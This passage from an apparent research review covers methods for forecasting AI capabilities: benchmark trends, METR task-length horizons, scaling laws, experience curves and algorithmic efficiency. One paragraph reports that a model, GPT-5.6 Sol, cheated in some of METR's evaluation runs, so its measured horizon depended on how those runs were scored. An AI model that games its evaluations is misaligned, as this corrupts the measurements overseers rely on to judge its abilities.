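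Ho and colleagues tested the line by fitting it only to models released by September 2024 and comparing its predictions with the following year's results. It slightly underestimated progress. They chose the date to be as unfavourable as possible, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model that month, and every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The small error is encouraging under those conditions, but even small errors on this scale can matter a lot in practice. By the team's conversion, 0.19 units correspond to a doubling in the length of software task that a model can complete.

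The shared scale also has a weakness with new benchmarks. When nearly every model scores close to zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the S-curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method then makes the benchmark look harder than it is. Forecasts for it would tend to be too low. A single number also can't show that a company has concentrated on one skill. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability implied, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse.

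### Is it worth going through general ability?

A forecaster can predict a benchmark score directly from a model's release date, or first predict the model's general ability and then work out the score from that. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared these approaches on 38 language models and six benchmarks, using two measures of general ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The other was PC-1, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best accounts for the differences between models. They left the benchmark they were predicting out of the PC-1 calculation.

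The two-step method fits a straight line from release date to general ability, using only models that were the best when released. It then fits a sigmoid from general ability to the benchmark score, using all the models. The second step has much more data than a direct forecast, because data from weaker models also helps establish how ability relates to the score.

The team sorted the models by release date into four equal groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They repeated this with training compute instead of release date. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in percentage points for the best models of each period.

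| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Predicting general ability first, then using it to predict benchmark scores, cut the error of date-based forecasts by between a quarter and a third. Release date also predicted scores better than compute in both two-step versions. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that release date stands in for both better methods and bigger training runs, whereas compute reflects only the latter. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, since only a few models in each period were the best of their time. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for a year or more ahead.

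The team then made real forecasts, which is a stronger test. They used the Elo-based method because most leading models had Elo ratings. For January 2026, they predicted a best score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of AI programming. The record at the time was 80.9%, about six points lower. They also predicted that the best score would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April.

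The forecast of the date was impressive, but the score itself is doubtful. OpenAI's audit suggested that about 82 of the 500 problems had serious flaws, and a model that scored 93.9% must have solved at least 50 of them. Those problems are hard to solve from the bug reports alone, so leaked answers may have raised the score.

Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low rather than too high, because they had fitted them almost entirely to models that came before reasoning models.

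The choice of scaffold affected the forecast more than the choice of curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one. Extending the simple scaffold's scores gives a predicted date of January 2028 for reaching 90%, almost two years later than the main forecast. For RE-Bench, which tests research engineering in machine learning, the 95% interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which almost certainly contains the right date but is too wide to help much with planning.

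### How big will the next record be?

A different method ignores dates and uses the number of records so far to predict how much each new record will improve on the last. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, got the idea from speedrunning, in which players compete to finish a video game as fast as possible. Popular games have dozens of recorded world records, whereas none of the machine-learning benchmarks in their data had more than 14. Across 25 speedrunning categories with 1,731 records, improvements shrank in a regular way as records accumulated.

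They then applied a similar model to 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, using data up to November 2021. They measured the size of each improvement as the fall in the log-odds of the error rate. In the model, the logarithm of that size equals α + β ln t plus random variation, where t is 1 for the first improvement, 2 for the second, and so on. α can differ between benchmarks, but the model is fitted to all of them together, so the estimate for a benchmark with only three or four records also uses data from the others.

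On average, α was −1.545 and β was −0.573, so the typical first improvement is 0.21 in log-odds, which would cut an error rate of 30% to about 26%. The second improvement is 0.14 and the tenth is 0.06. If β were below −1, the improvements would shrink so quickly that their total stayed finite, and the error rate would level off above zero. The average β shows no sign of such a floor, although most benchmarks must have one because their answer keys contain mistakes.

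To test their machine-learning model, Erdil and Sevilla hid the last improvement on each of 254 benchmarks. The model's average error in predicting it was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% for a forecast of no improvement. That baseline is easy to beat, because every benchmark in the test was known to have improved again. The model also doesn't predict when the next record will come, so it can't forecast the score on a given date by itself.

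The model is more useful for judging how surprising a jump was. Improvements vary widely in size, and the logarithm of their size has a standard deviation of about 1.2 when differences between benchmarks are included. AlexNet's improvement on ImageNet was 0.57 in log-odds, four times the typical size for a second improvement. The model gives an improvement at least that large a chance of about 12%. Minerva's improvement on MATH was 2.6, twelve times the typical first improvement, and the chance of one that large was under 2%. Erdil and Sevilla conclude that an improvement ten times the usual size should happen at most once in about fifty records. With hundreds of benchmarks in use, that implies several such jumps, and people will mostly remember those.

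### Doubling times for task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They paid skilled professionals to attempt most of 170 tasks, mainly in software, and recorded how long the successful attempts took. The tasks ranged from choosing which of four files is a shell script, which takes about three seconds, to projects that take many hours. AI systems then attempted each task about eight times.

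For each AI system, the team fitted a curve to its success rate against task length, measured as the time a human needs. The probability of success is σ(β(ln h − ln t)), where σ is the sigmoid function, t is the task length and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is called the system's 50% time horizon. It was two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3. The system itself usually works for much less time than its horizon.

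The last step is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon against release date. A straight line on that scale means the horizon doubles at regular intervals, and between 2019 and early 2025 it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months (95% interval 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues extended the line and estimated that the horizon would reach one month (167 working hours) around the middle of 2029. They also noted that o3 was well above the line and that progress since 2024 might be faster, which would move the date to about 2027.

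Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no known maximum, so an S-curve is a poor choice for extending it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the early part of an S-curve looks like steady doubling and gives almost no indication of where it will level off. When METR compared curves in March 2025, steady doubling fitted much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date.

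The best model in METR's March 2025 data was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, with a horizon of about an hour. Among later models, the longest horizon METR has listed is for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's data file lists that horizon as 17.4 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55.1. The forecasts in the table start from the one-hour horizon and project it 407 days ahead.

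| Doubling time | Scores behind it | Implied horizon in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.9 hours |
| 143 days | 2024 only | 7.2 hours |
| 131 days | 2023 to late 2025, revised tasks | 8.6 hours |
| 89 days | 2024 to late 2025, revised tasks | 23.8 hours |

The forecast from the long-run trend was too low by a factor of more than four and fell below the measured interval. The forecast from the 2024 trend alone was closer but still too low. The other two doubling times come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, so nobody could have used them in early 2025. They show how much the forecast depends on which years are included.

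Progress also outpaced forecasts over a shorter period. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she guessed 24. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already measured about 12 hours. The measurements are noisy, however, and two later models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, measured only about six.

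METR's January revision had changed the trend even though the models were the same. It raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. This shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

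### Are the horizons reliable enough to extend?

A trend in time horizons could be misleading if a tenfold increase in task length were harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily at other lengths. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

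This is not the whole reason for the fast recent trend, because progress sped up after models got past 30 minutes instead of slowing. On METR's revised tasks, the best horizon grew about 17-fold in the 23 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, which covered the easy stretch. It grew about 17-fold again in the 13 months to April 2026, entirely on the harder stretch. Fithian's result makes the speed-up look more impressive, since the faster growth came where progress was harder. Even at the bottom of the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, the doubling time in the second period is about 132 days, compared with 174 in the first.

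The human timings are another possible source of error, because METR treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in the timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not rule out a bias in the doubling time if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks.

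For forecasting, METR's estimate of the growth rate is more trustworthy than its estimates of the horizons themselves. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate, and it shifts a forecast date by only a few months. If every horizon were half as long as METR estimates, the forecast date for a one-month horizon would be one doubling time later.

The level of the time horizon became harder to measure in 2026. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and METR warns that its tasks cannot give reliable horizons above 16 hours. METR (2026) also found that the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), the horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more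 than 270 hours if they counted as successes. At a doubling time of 89 days, that difference is more than a year of progress.

### Eight curves and a change of slope

The time horizons grew faster after 2024, and progress on several other measures also sped up. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) is the most thorough comparison of ways to extend these trends. Epoch fitted eight curves to four measures of progress. The first two were its own capabilities index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third combined several mathematics benchmarks, including FrontierMath and the hardest MATH problems, on a shared ability scale. The fourth did the same for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools.

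| Curve | Assumption about progress |
|---|---|
| Single straight line | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | One straight line for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One straight line, or two with a break at the date that fits best |
| Log-augmented line | Gains that speed up very slowly |
| Quadratic | A yearly gain that grows by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | Progress in proportion to a power of time greater than one |
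| Exponential | A yearly gain that grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | Gains that become infinite at a fixed date |

Epoch imitated real forecasting by fitting each curve to the early data, with a minimum of four or five points, and predicting all later observations. It then added one observation and repeated the process. It judged the curves mainly by their average error up to six months ahead. Epoch also dropped observations to see whether the curves' ranking changed, and prepared the data in four ways so that a burst of frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

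Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models did best on three of the four measures. On those, reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no sign of a speed-up. Epoch suggests this is because developers had not aimed their recent training at work with so few attempts and no tools. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, too few to detect a change reliably.

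The success of the reasoning split shows that the trend changed, but it is weaker evidence of how well anyone could have forecast the change. Epoch chose its eight curves in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had become a separate group. A forecaster in early 2024 had no such models to fit a line to and no reason to include that curve. Epoch also found that several of the accelerating curves did well on each measure, so it could not tell from the data how fast future progress would be. These curves give similar forecasts over six months, but the hyperbola and the straight line eventually give very different ones.

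The cause and date of the change are also less clear than the label suggests. Epoch notes that several changes came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing for each answer. Ho and colleagues estimated the date of the break from Epoch's index and got April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1. The index rose 0.35 units a year before the break and 0.69 units a year after it.

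Forecasters can watch for breaks like this in real time, but they will get many false alarms. In simulated data, the method of Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling of speed within two or three months. In simulations where nothing had changed, it still reported a speed-up 38% of the time on average. A forecaster who switched to a steeper line at every alarm would often do so for no reason, but waiting for certainty would mean missing much of the change.

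### The evidence of acceleration in late 2026

The trend may have steepened again since Epoch's comparison. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied progress from inside the company, using an internal version of Epoch's index. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the main result was that capabilities there had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times.

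The earlier period in this comparison already includes the faster progress that came with reasoning models. If the rate of progress on Epoch's public index also doubled, from 0.55 to 1.1 units a year, a trend line drawn in October 2025 would be 0.55 units too low by October 2026. That is the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Using Ho and colleagues' conversion, the predicted time horizon would be too short by a factor of 7.6.

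METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The estimate also covers only one company and has a wide range, and a forecaster could easily mistake a change at the low end, 1.3 times, for noise. But the FrontierMath scores and METR's public horizons also exceeded the trends fitted to earlier data, so the errors are in the same direction.

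How far to extend the faster trend depends on why progress sped up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with the research. If that is right, better models speed up the work on their successors, and a straight line will keep predicting too little progress for as long as this continues. If the speed-up came mainly from a one-off change in training, a new straight line should soon predict well again, as the line through ImageNet scores did after 2012. Public scores up to late 2026 fit either explanation.

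Even a steep trend on one kind of task may not apply to others. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's updated measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

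Epoch had given the same warning in April. The three measures on which progress sped up cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. A forecaster who extends one of those trends to work that depends on judgement assumes that progress there will be equally fast. METR's first results on such tasks suggest that AI is at least starting from a lower level.

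## How well do experience curves and scaling laws predict AI performance?

A trend line over time leaves out the causes of improvement, so its forecasts are wrong when the pace changes. Experience curves and scaling laws instead relate performance to an input, such as the number of units a factory has made or the compute used to train a model. Forecasters who expect the input to grow faster can adjust their forecasts. This approach has predicted the loss of language models well, but it has been much less accurate for benchmark scores and the timing of progress, partly because forecasters underestimated how quickly researchers would learn to get better performance from the same compute.

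### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 the engineer T. Wright noticed that each time the total number of aircraft built doubled, the labour needed per aircraft fell by the same fraction. Wright's law generalizes this to cost = c·Z^ω, where Z is cumulative output and ω is negative. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^ω. Early studies found that costs fell by about 20% per doubling, which makes ω about −0.32.

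Moore's law is best known as a rule about the number of transistors on a chip, but forecasters also use the name for any cost that falls exponentially with time. The formula is cost = c·e^(μt), where t is the date and μ is negative. It does not account for how much anyone has produced.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast if cumulative output Z grows exponentially. Substituting Z = Z₀e^(rt) into Wright's law gives cost = c·Z₀^ω·e^(ωrt), which is Moore's law with μ = ωr. For solar panels, ω is −0.38 and r is 0.318 a year, so Wright's law implies that prices fall at a rate of 0.121 a year. The rate measured directly from prices and dates is also 0.121, or about 11% a year.

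Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested both laws on 51 technologies, including transistors, wind turbines, beer, milk and many chemicals. For every six-year window in each technology's records, they estimated μ and ω from the five yearly changes and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. Their Wright's law forecasts used the true later production figures, which a real forecaster would have had to guess.

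Even with that help, Wright's law did only slightly better, and its lead was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. The errors of the two laws usually had the same sign and a similar size. Nagy and colleagues found much the same in 2013 with very similar data. But a 2008 study found Wright's law far superior, and other studies have found costs falling exponentially where experience did not grow exponentially.

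Wright's law is hard to tell apart from a plain time trend because cumulative output grows more steadily than yearly production. By Lafond and colleagues' approximation, if production grows by about 10% a year, the growth of the cumulative total fluctuates only about 22% as much as the growth of production. Wright's law would have an advantage if cumulative output grew unevenly, because a forecaster could then see costs respond to it.

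Lafond and colleagues also worked out how large the forecast errors should be. In the simplest version, the expected squared error in the logarithm of the cost is K²(τ + τ²/m), where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of yearly changes used for fitting, and K is the size of the random yearly changes. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from uncertainty about the slope. With K = 0.153, the figure for solar, and m = 5, a typical error is a factor of 1.6 after five years and 2.3 after ten. The observed errors were consistent with the theory once they allowed for shocks that carry over from one year to the next. Few forecasts of AI performance include an error estimate that anyone has checked against observed errors.

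The technologies came from published studies of experience curves, so the sample probably favours products that follow one. Lafond and colleagues also stress that nobody has established whether producing more causes costs to fall. This matters most to someone deciding how much to spend, because a Moore's law forecast is the same at any level of spending.

### From aircraft to neural networks

An experience curve for AI replaces cost with error rate and cumulative output with training compute. The formula is E = kC^(−a), where E is the error rate, C is the training compute, and k and a are positive constants that the forecaster estimates from past systems. Doubling the compute multiplies the error by 2^(−a), so halving the error takes 2^(1/a) times the compute. If a is 0.1, each doubling cuts the error by 6.7%, and halving it takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times the compute.

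| Exponent a | Fall in error per doubling of compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.4% | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.08 | 5.4% | about 5,800 times |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 1,024 times |
| 0.25 | 15.9% | 16 times |
| 0.32 (early aircraft studies) | 20% | about 9 times |

The exponents measured in AI are mostly small, so a slight change in the exponent can greatly change a forecast of the required compute. Lowering the exponent a from 0.1 to 0.08 multiplies the compute needed to halve the error by nearly six.

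The equivalence between Wright's law and Moore's law also applies to scaling laws. The compute used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year from 2012 to 2019. With an exponent *a* of 0.1, this growth alone would halve the error every three years. Steady growth in compute would produce a straight line on a chart of the logarithm of the error against time, and *more on progress in image recognition* (srconstantin, 2017) found roughly straight lines on several image benchmarks. A forecast based on compute therefore differs from one based on time only if the forecaster expects the growth rate of compute to change.

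What counts as experience is less obvious in AI than in manufacturing. It could be compute, training data or research effort. An aircraft factory gains experience over its whole history, whereas training compute usually refers to a single model. A company with enough money can use a hundred times more compute on its next model without building any models of intermediate size. Wright's curve also includes improvements in how the factory works. A scaling law usually describes one method at different sizes, so it leaves out new methods, which caused several of the largest jumps in benchmark scores.

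The mathematics can also make experience curves and scaling laws look more alike than they are. In *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Novikov (2026) writes that engineers planning a language model use Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft". In the simplest version of his model, a learner masters each situation the first time it meets it. If there are K equally likely situations, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar one falls roughly as e^(−t/K) after t encounters. If a few situations are common and many are rare, the chance falls as a power law, because the learner keeps meeting rare ones for the first time.

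The shape of the curve thus depends mainly on the mix of tasks, and Novikov concludes that nobody can infer from it how the learner works internally. Wright's law may hold for solar panels for quite different reasons than a power law holds for neural networks, so the long record of Wright's law is little evidence that the power law will continue to hold. Novikov's model also leaves out generalisation, which neural networks depend on to handle new situations that resemble old ones.

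### Predicting loss

The best evidence for scaling laws concerns loss, the measure of a model's prediction error. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) reports that Hestness, Narang and colleagues, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), found that loss fell as a power law of the amount of training data in machine translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) accepts that this pattern is strikingly consistent, but argues that it can't be used to predict the error of a particular model design.

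In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss falls in proportion to C^(−0.054), where C is the training compute, if developers divide that compute well between model size and data. Halving the loss would take about 375,000 times the compute, but much smaller reductions are still useful. Cutting the loss by 5%, from 3.0 to 2.85, takes about 2.6 times the compute and lowers perplexity, the score used on the Penn Treebank, from 20 to 17.

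*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later studies and finds that nearly all report an exponent of about 0.05 when they fit a power law with no floor. Because text is partly unpredictable, loss cannot fall to zero, so many researchers now use L = L∞ + A·C^(−α), where L∞ is the floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this a "local empirical model" because the exponent can differ from one range or type of experiment to another.

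Kaplan and colleagues expected their own law to fail eventually. Two of their equations contradicted each other at sizes far beyond those they had tested, though small changes in the exponents greatly shifted the point where this happened. Their advice on dividing compute between model size and training data also soon became outdated. Later work, notably DeepMind's on Chinchilla, recommended smaller models trained on more data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates how much extra compute a developer following the older advice would need to match one following the newer. The 2020 curve described what one training method could achieve with a given amount of compute, and a better method was available.

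OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is a stronger test because the company made it in advance. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI trained smaller models with the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this fit to predict the model's final loss on the company's own code, which was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate, though it used no partial results from GPT-4's training.

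That is a far longer extrapolation than any of the successful benchmark forecasts made from training compute. But it is only one forecast, and OpenAI published it only after it knew the result. OpenAI had also spent much of the project making its training behave predictably at different sizes, because it could not feasibly tune a run that large by trial and error. The result shows that a developer can forecast the loss of its own next model when it keeps the method fixed. Forecasting is much harder for an outsider who doesn't know the method, or for anyone looking several years ahead.

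### Why loss does not give a benchmark score

A benchmark score depends on a small, unusual set of tokens, while loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test text belong to mathematical solutions, and a model's average loss on them falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The overall loss falls by only 0.001, too little to notice on a chart. But the probability that a model writes a particular answer is e^(−S), where S is the sum of its losses on the answer's tokens. For a 20-token answer, that probability rises from e^(−4) to e^(−2), or from 1.8% to 13.5%.

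The same arithmetic magnifies errors in the forecast. If the predicted loss on those tokens is off by up to 0.05 per token, the sum over 20 tokens can be off by as much as 1, and the predicted probability of the right answer by a factor of 2.7. Even an excellent forecast by OpenAI of GPT-4's loss on computer code could therefore have left a wide range of possible scores on a programming test.

Forecasters can try to fit a second curve that links loss to scores. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* suggests combining such a curve with scaling laws to predict the compute needed to reach a given score. But if scores stay at chance until loss falls below a threshold, forecasters may not know that threshold until a model crosses it. The paper also notes that trends in existing models may not hold for larger ones.

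Developers also do a lot to raise scores after the training that a scaling law covers. Majority voting, for instance, raised Minerva's MATH scores without changing its loss. Reinforcement learning and better software tools can also produce gains that an earlier loss curve doesn't capture. This may be why release date predicted scores better than training compute in Pimpale and colleagues' two-step forecasts.

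### The projected cost of a better ImageNet score

Another approach relates benchmark errors directly to compute, without using loss. Neil Thompson and colleagues did this in the first version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), after examining 1,058 research papers. They started from a rough theoretical minimum. Halving a typical statistical error takes at least four times the data. A neural network with more parameters than training examples then needs four times the parameters as well. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises 16-fold.

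The real systems needed far more compute than that. Thompson and colleagues estimated that the compute used on ImageNet grew as the ninth power of performance (95% interval 7 to 13.9), so halving the error took about 512 times the compute. When they measured the total capacity of the training hardware instead, the power was about 14.

Thompson and colleagues used the second measure to project the cost of further progress. The best system misclassified 11.5% of ImageNet photographs when allowed one guess for each. They projected that cutting the error rate to 5% would take 100,000 times more compute and cost about $100 billion. Another curve that fitted the data about as well gave a cost of $10^19. They did not expect anyone to pay such sums, and concluded that deep learning would need much more efficient methods to reach targets like this.

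In 2022 the team repeated the analysis with 1,527 papers in an updated version of *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, which can be used to check the first projection. The table uses the power-law curves from both versions and gives computation in arithmetic operations, rounded to the nearest power of ten. COCO tests object detection, and CoNLL 2003 tests whether a system can find names in text.

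| Test and target error | Best error, 2020 version | Best error, 2022 version | Compute for target, 2020 version | Compute for target, 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 5% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 10^28 | 10^26 |
| COCO, 30% | 46.7% | 38.7% | 10^32 | 10^23 |
| CoNLL 2003, 2% | 6.5% | 5.4% | 10^52 | 10^39 |

Between 2020 and 2022, the estimated compute needed fell 100-fold for ImageNet and a billionfold for COCO. On ImageNet, the 2020 curve implied that reaching 9.0% error would take about 30 times the compute needed for 11.5%. The 2022 curve puts the compute for 9.0% at about 10^23 operations, the same power of ten as the 2020 estimate for 11.5%. On COCO, the 2020 curve implied that the progress made by 2022 would take several thousand times more compute, but the 2022 curve shows no increase.

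Part of the problem was that few papers reported their compute, and the 2022 curve for COCO was still fitted to only 20 models. When measurements of compute are noisy, the fitted relationship between compute and error comes out too flat, which makes any further improvement appear to require enormous amounts of compute. Between the two versions, the power fell from about 50 to 16 for COCO and from about 14 to 10.8 for ImageNet.

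The team was right that progress would depend on efficiency as well as compute, and its figures could be used to forecast the gains from efficiency. In both versions, three years of better methods helped about as much as ten times the compute. At that rate, the 100,000-fold gap of 2020 would close in 15 years with no extra compute, and the 567-fold gap of 2022 in a little over eight. These forecasts imply slow progress, but they are much more useful than a price of $100 billion at fixed efficiency.

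Thompson and colleagues also warned that forecasts built from small experiments can mislead. NASNet, a family of image networks, improved so quickly with size that its curve implied an error of 6.85% at the compute of one of the largest image models, more than two percentage points lower than any real system had achieved. The curve was steep because NASNet's small versions were far from the best results possible with little compute. A steep curve within one family is good evidence about the frontier only if its smaller members are also close to the frontier.

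### Getting more out of the same compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured progress in methods by the compute needed to reach a fixed score. They used AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, 79.1% with five guesses per image. They retrained later networks from scratch with nearly the same settings and counted the operations each had used when it first reached that accuracy. By 2019, EfficientNet-B0 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet had in 2012. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and used half as many operations per pass.

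The 44-fold gain over seven years means that the required compute halved every 16 months. Moore's law in its original form would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The 44-fold figure is sensitive to small choices, though. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold.

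Forecasters combine the two kinds of progress into effective compute, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. Effective compute then takes the place of C in the formula for error. If a is 0.1, a 44-fold gain in efficiency cuts the error by 31% with no increase in training compute. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the effective compute of the largest experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, through an increase in compute of about 300,000-fold and a 25-fold gain in efficiency.

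They were unsure whether the ImageNet trend would carry over to other tasks, and efficiency has improved faster for language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, from Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an academic team, that imply halving times of eight, six and 7.5 months, respectively. A forecaster who applied the ImageNet rate to language models would have expected efficiency to grow by about 70% a year, but it was roughly tripling.

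Some economists include researchers as an input alongside compute because researchers develop better methods. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) use the formula Y = A·K^0.2·L^0.8, where Y is a measure of progress, K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of computer scientists and A sets the scale. They assumed that compute's exponent equals the share of output that American research firms do not spend on pay, about 0.2, rather than fitting the exponents to AI progress.

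If computing power doubles every two years, this formula predicts that compute alone will double output every ten years. That fits the growth of AI papers and patents, which doubled about every ten years. But the formula greatly underestimated progress on benchmarks. Benchmark measures, including an index that Douglas and Verstyuk built from 8,858 combinations of task and dataset, doubled every two and a half to three years.

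Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that AI's share of all computing has grown. The compute used for notable individual models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. Raising compute to the power 0.2 gives a doubling every two and a half years, close to the benchmark figure. The match is encouraging, but they looked for faster growth in compute only after the formula had fallen short. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson also give a reason to doubt the exponent in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022). Using 151 image-recognition models, they estimate that research with deep learning depends about five times more heavily on equipment than American science and engineering in general.

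### The biological anchors forecast

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using guesses based on the human brain, evolution and other biological comparisons. It then projected when growth in effective compute would make that amount available. Its central forecast was in the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, compares Cotra's inputs with later estimates from Epoch AI. Her model and a later one by the researcher Tom Davidson projected that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The forecasts of spending and of the price of compute were fairly close. The largest error was in algorithmic efficiency, which both models expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%. This error accounts for roughly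 three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. The rest came from underestimating growth in compute itself, including growth from longer training runs.

Small differences in yearly growth matter a great deal because the model had to cover about 12 powers of ten, according to the retrospective. That takes 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra's main source on efficiency was Hernandez and Brown's paper, and she wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. She assumed slower progress than they had estimated because large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow test such as ImageNet, but nobody could yet do so for a transformative AI. The adjustment was sensible but moved the forecast in the wrong direction. Dropping it would have fixed less than a third of the error in efficiency, because most of the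 error came from applying an ImageNet rate to language models. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured efficiency grows much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

At the time, the blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the result depended on one or two uncertain numbers, such as efficiency. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, objected that some new approach would make the calculation irrelevant. According to the retrospective, nothing so drastic has happened, and the 2024 shift to reasoning models, which use more computing on each answer, was too small to explain the error. That shift did break the trends in benchmark scores, however, so it mattered more for forecasts of next year's scores than for a forecast spanning 12 powers of ten.

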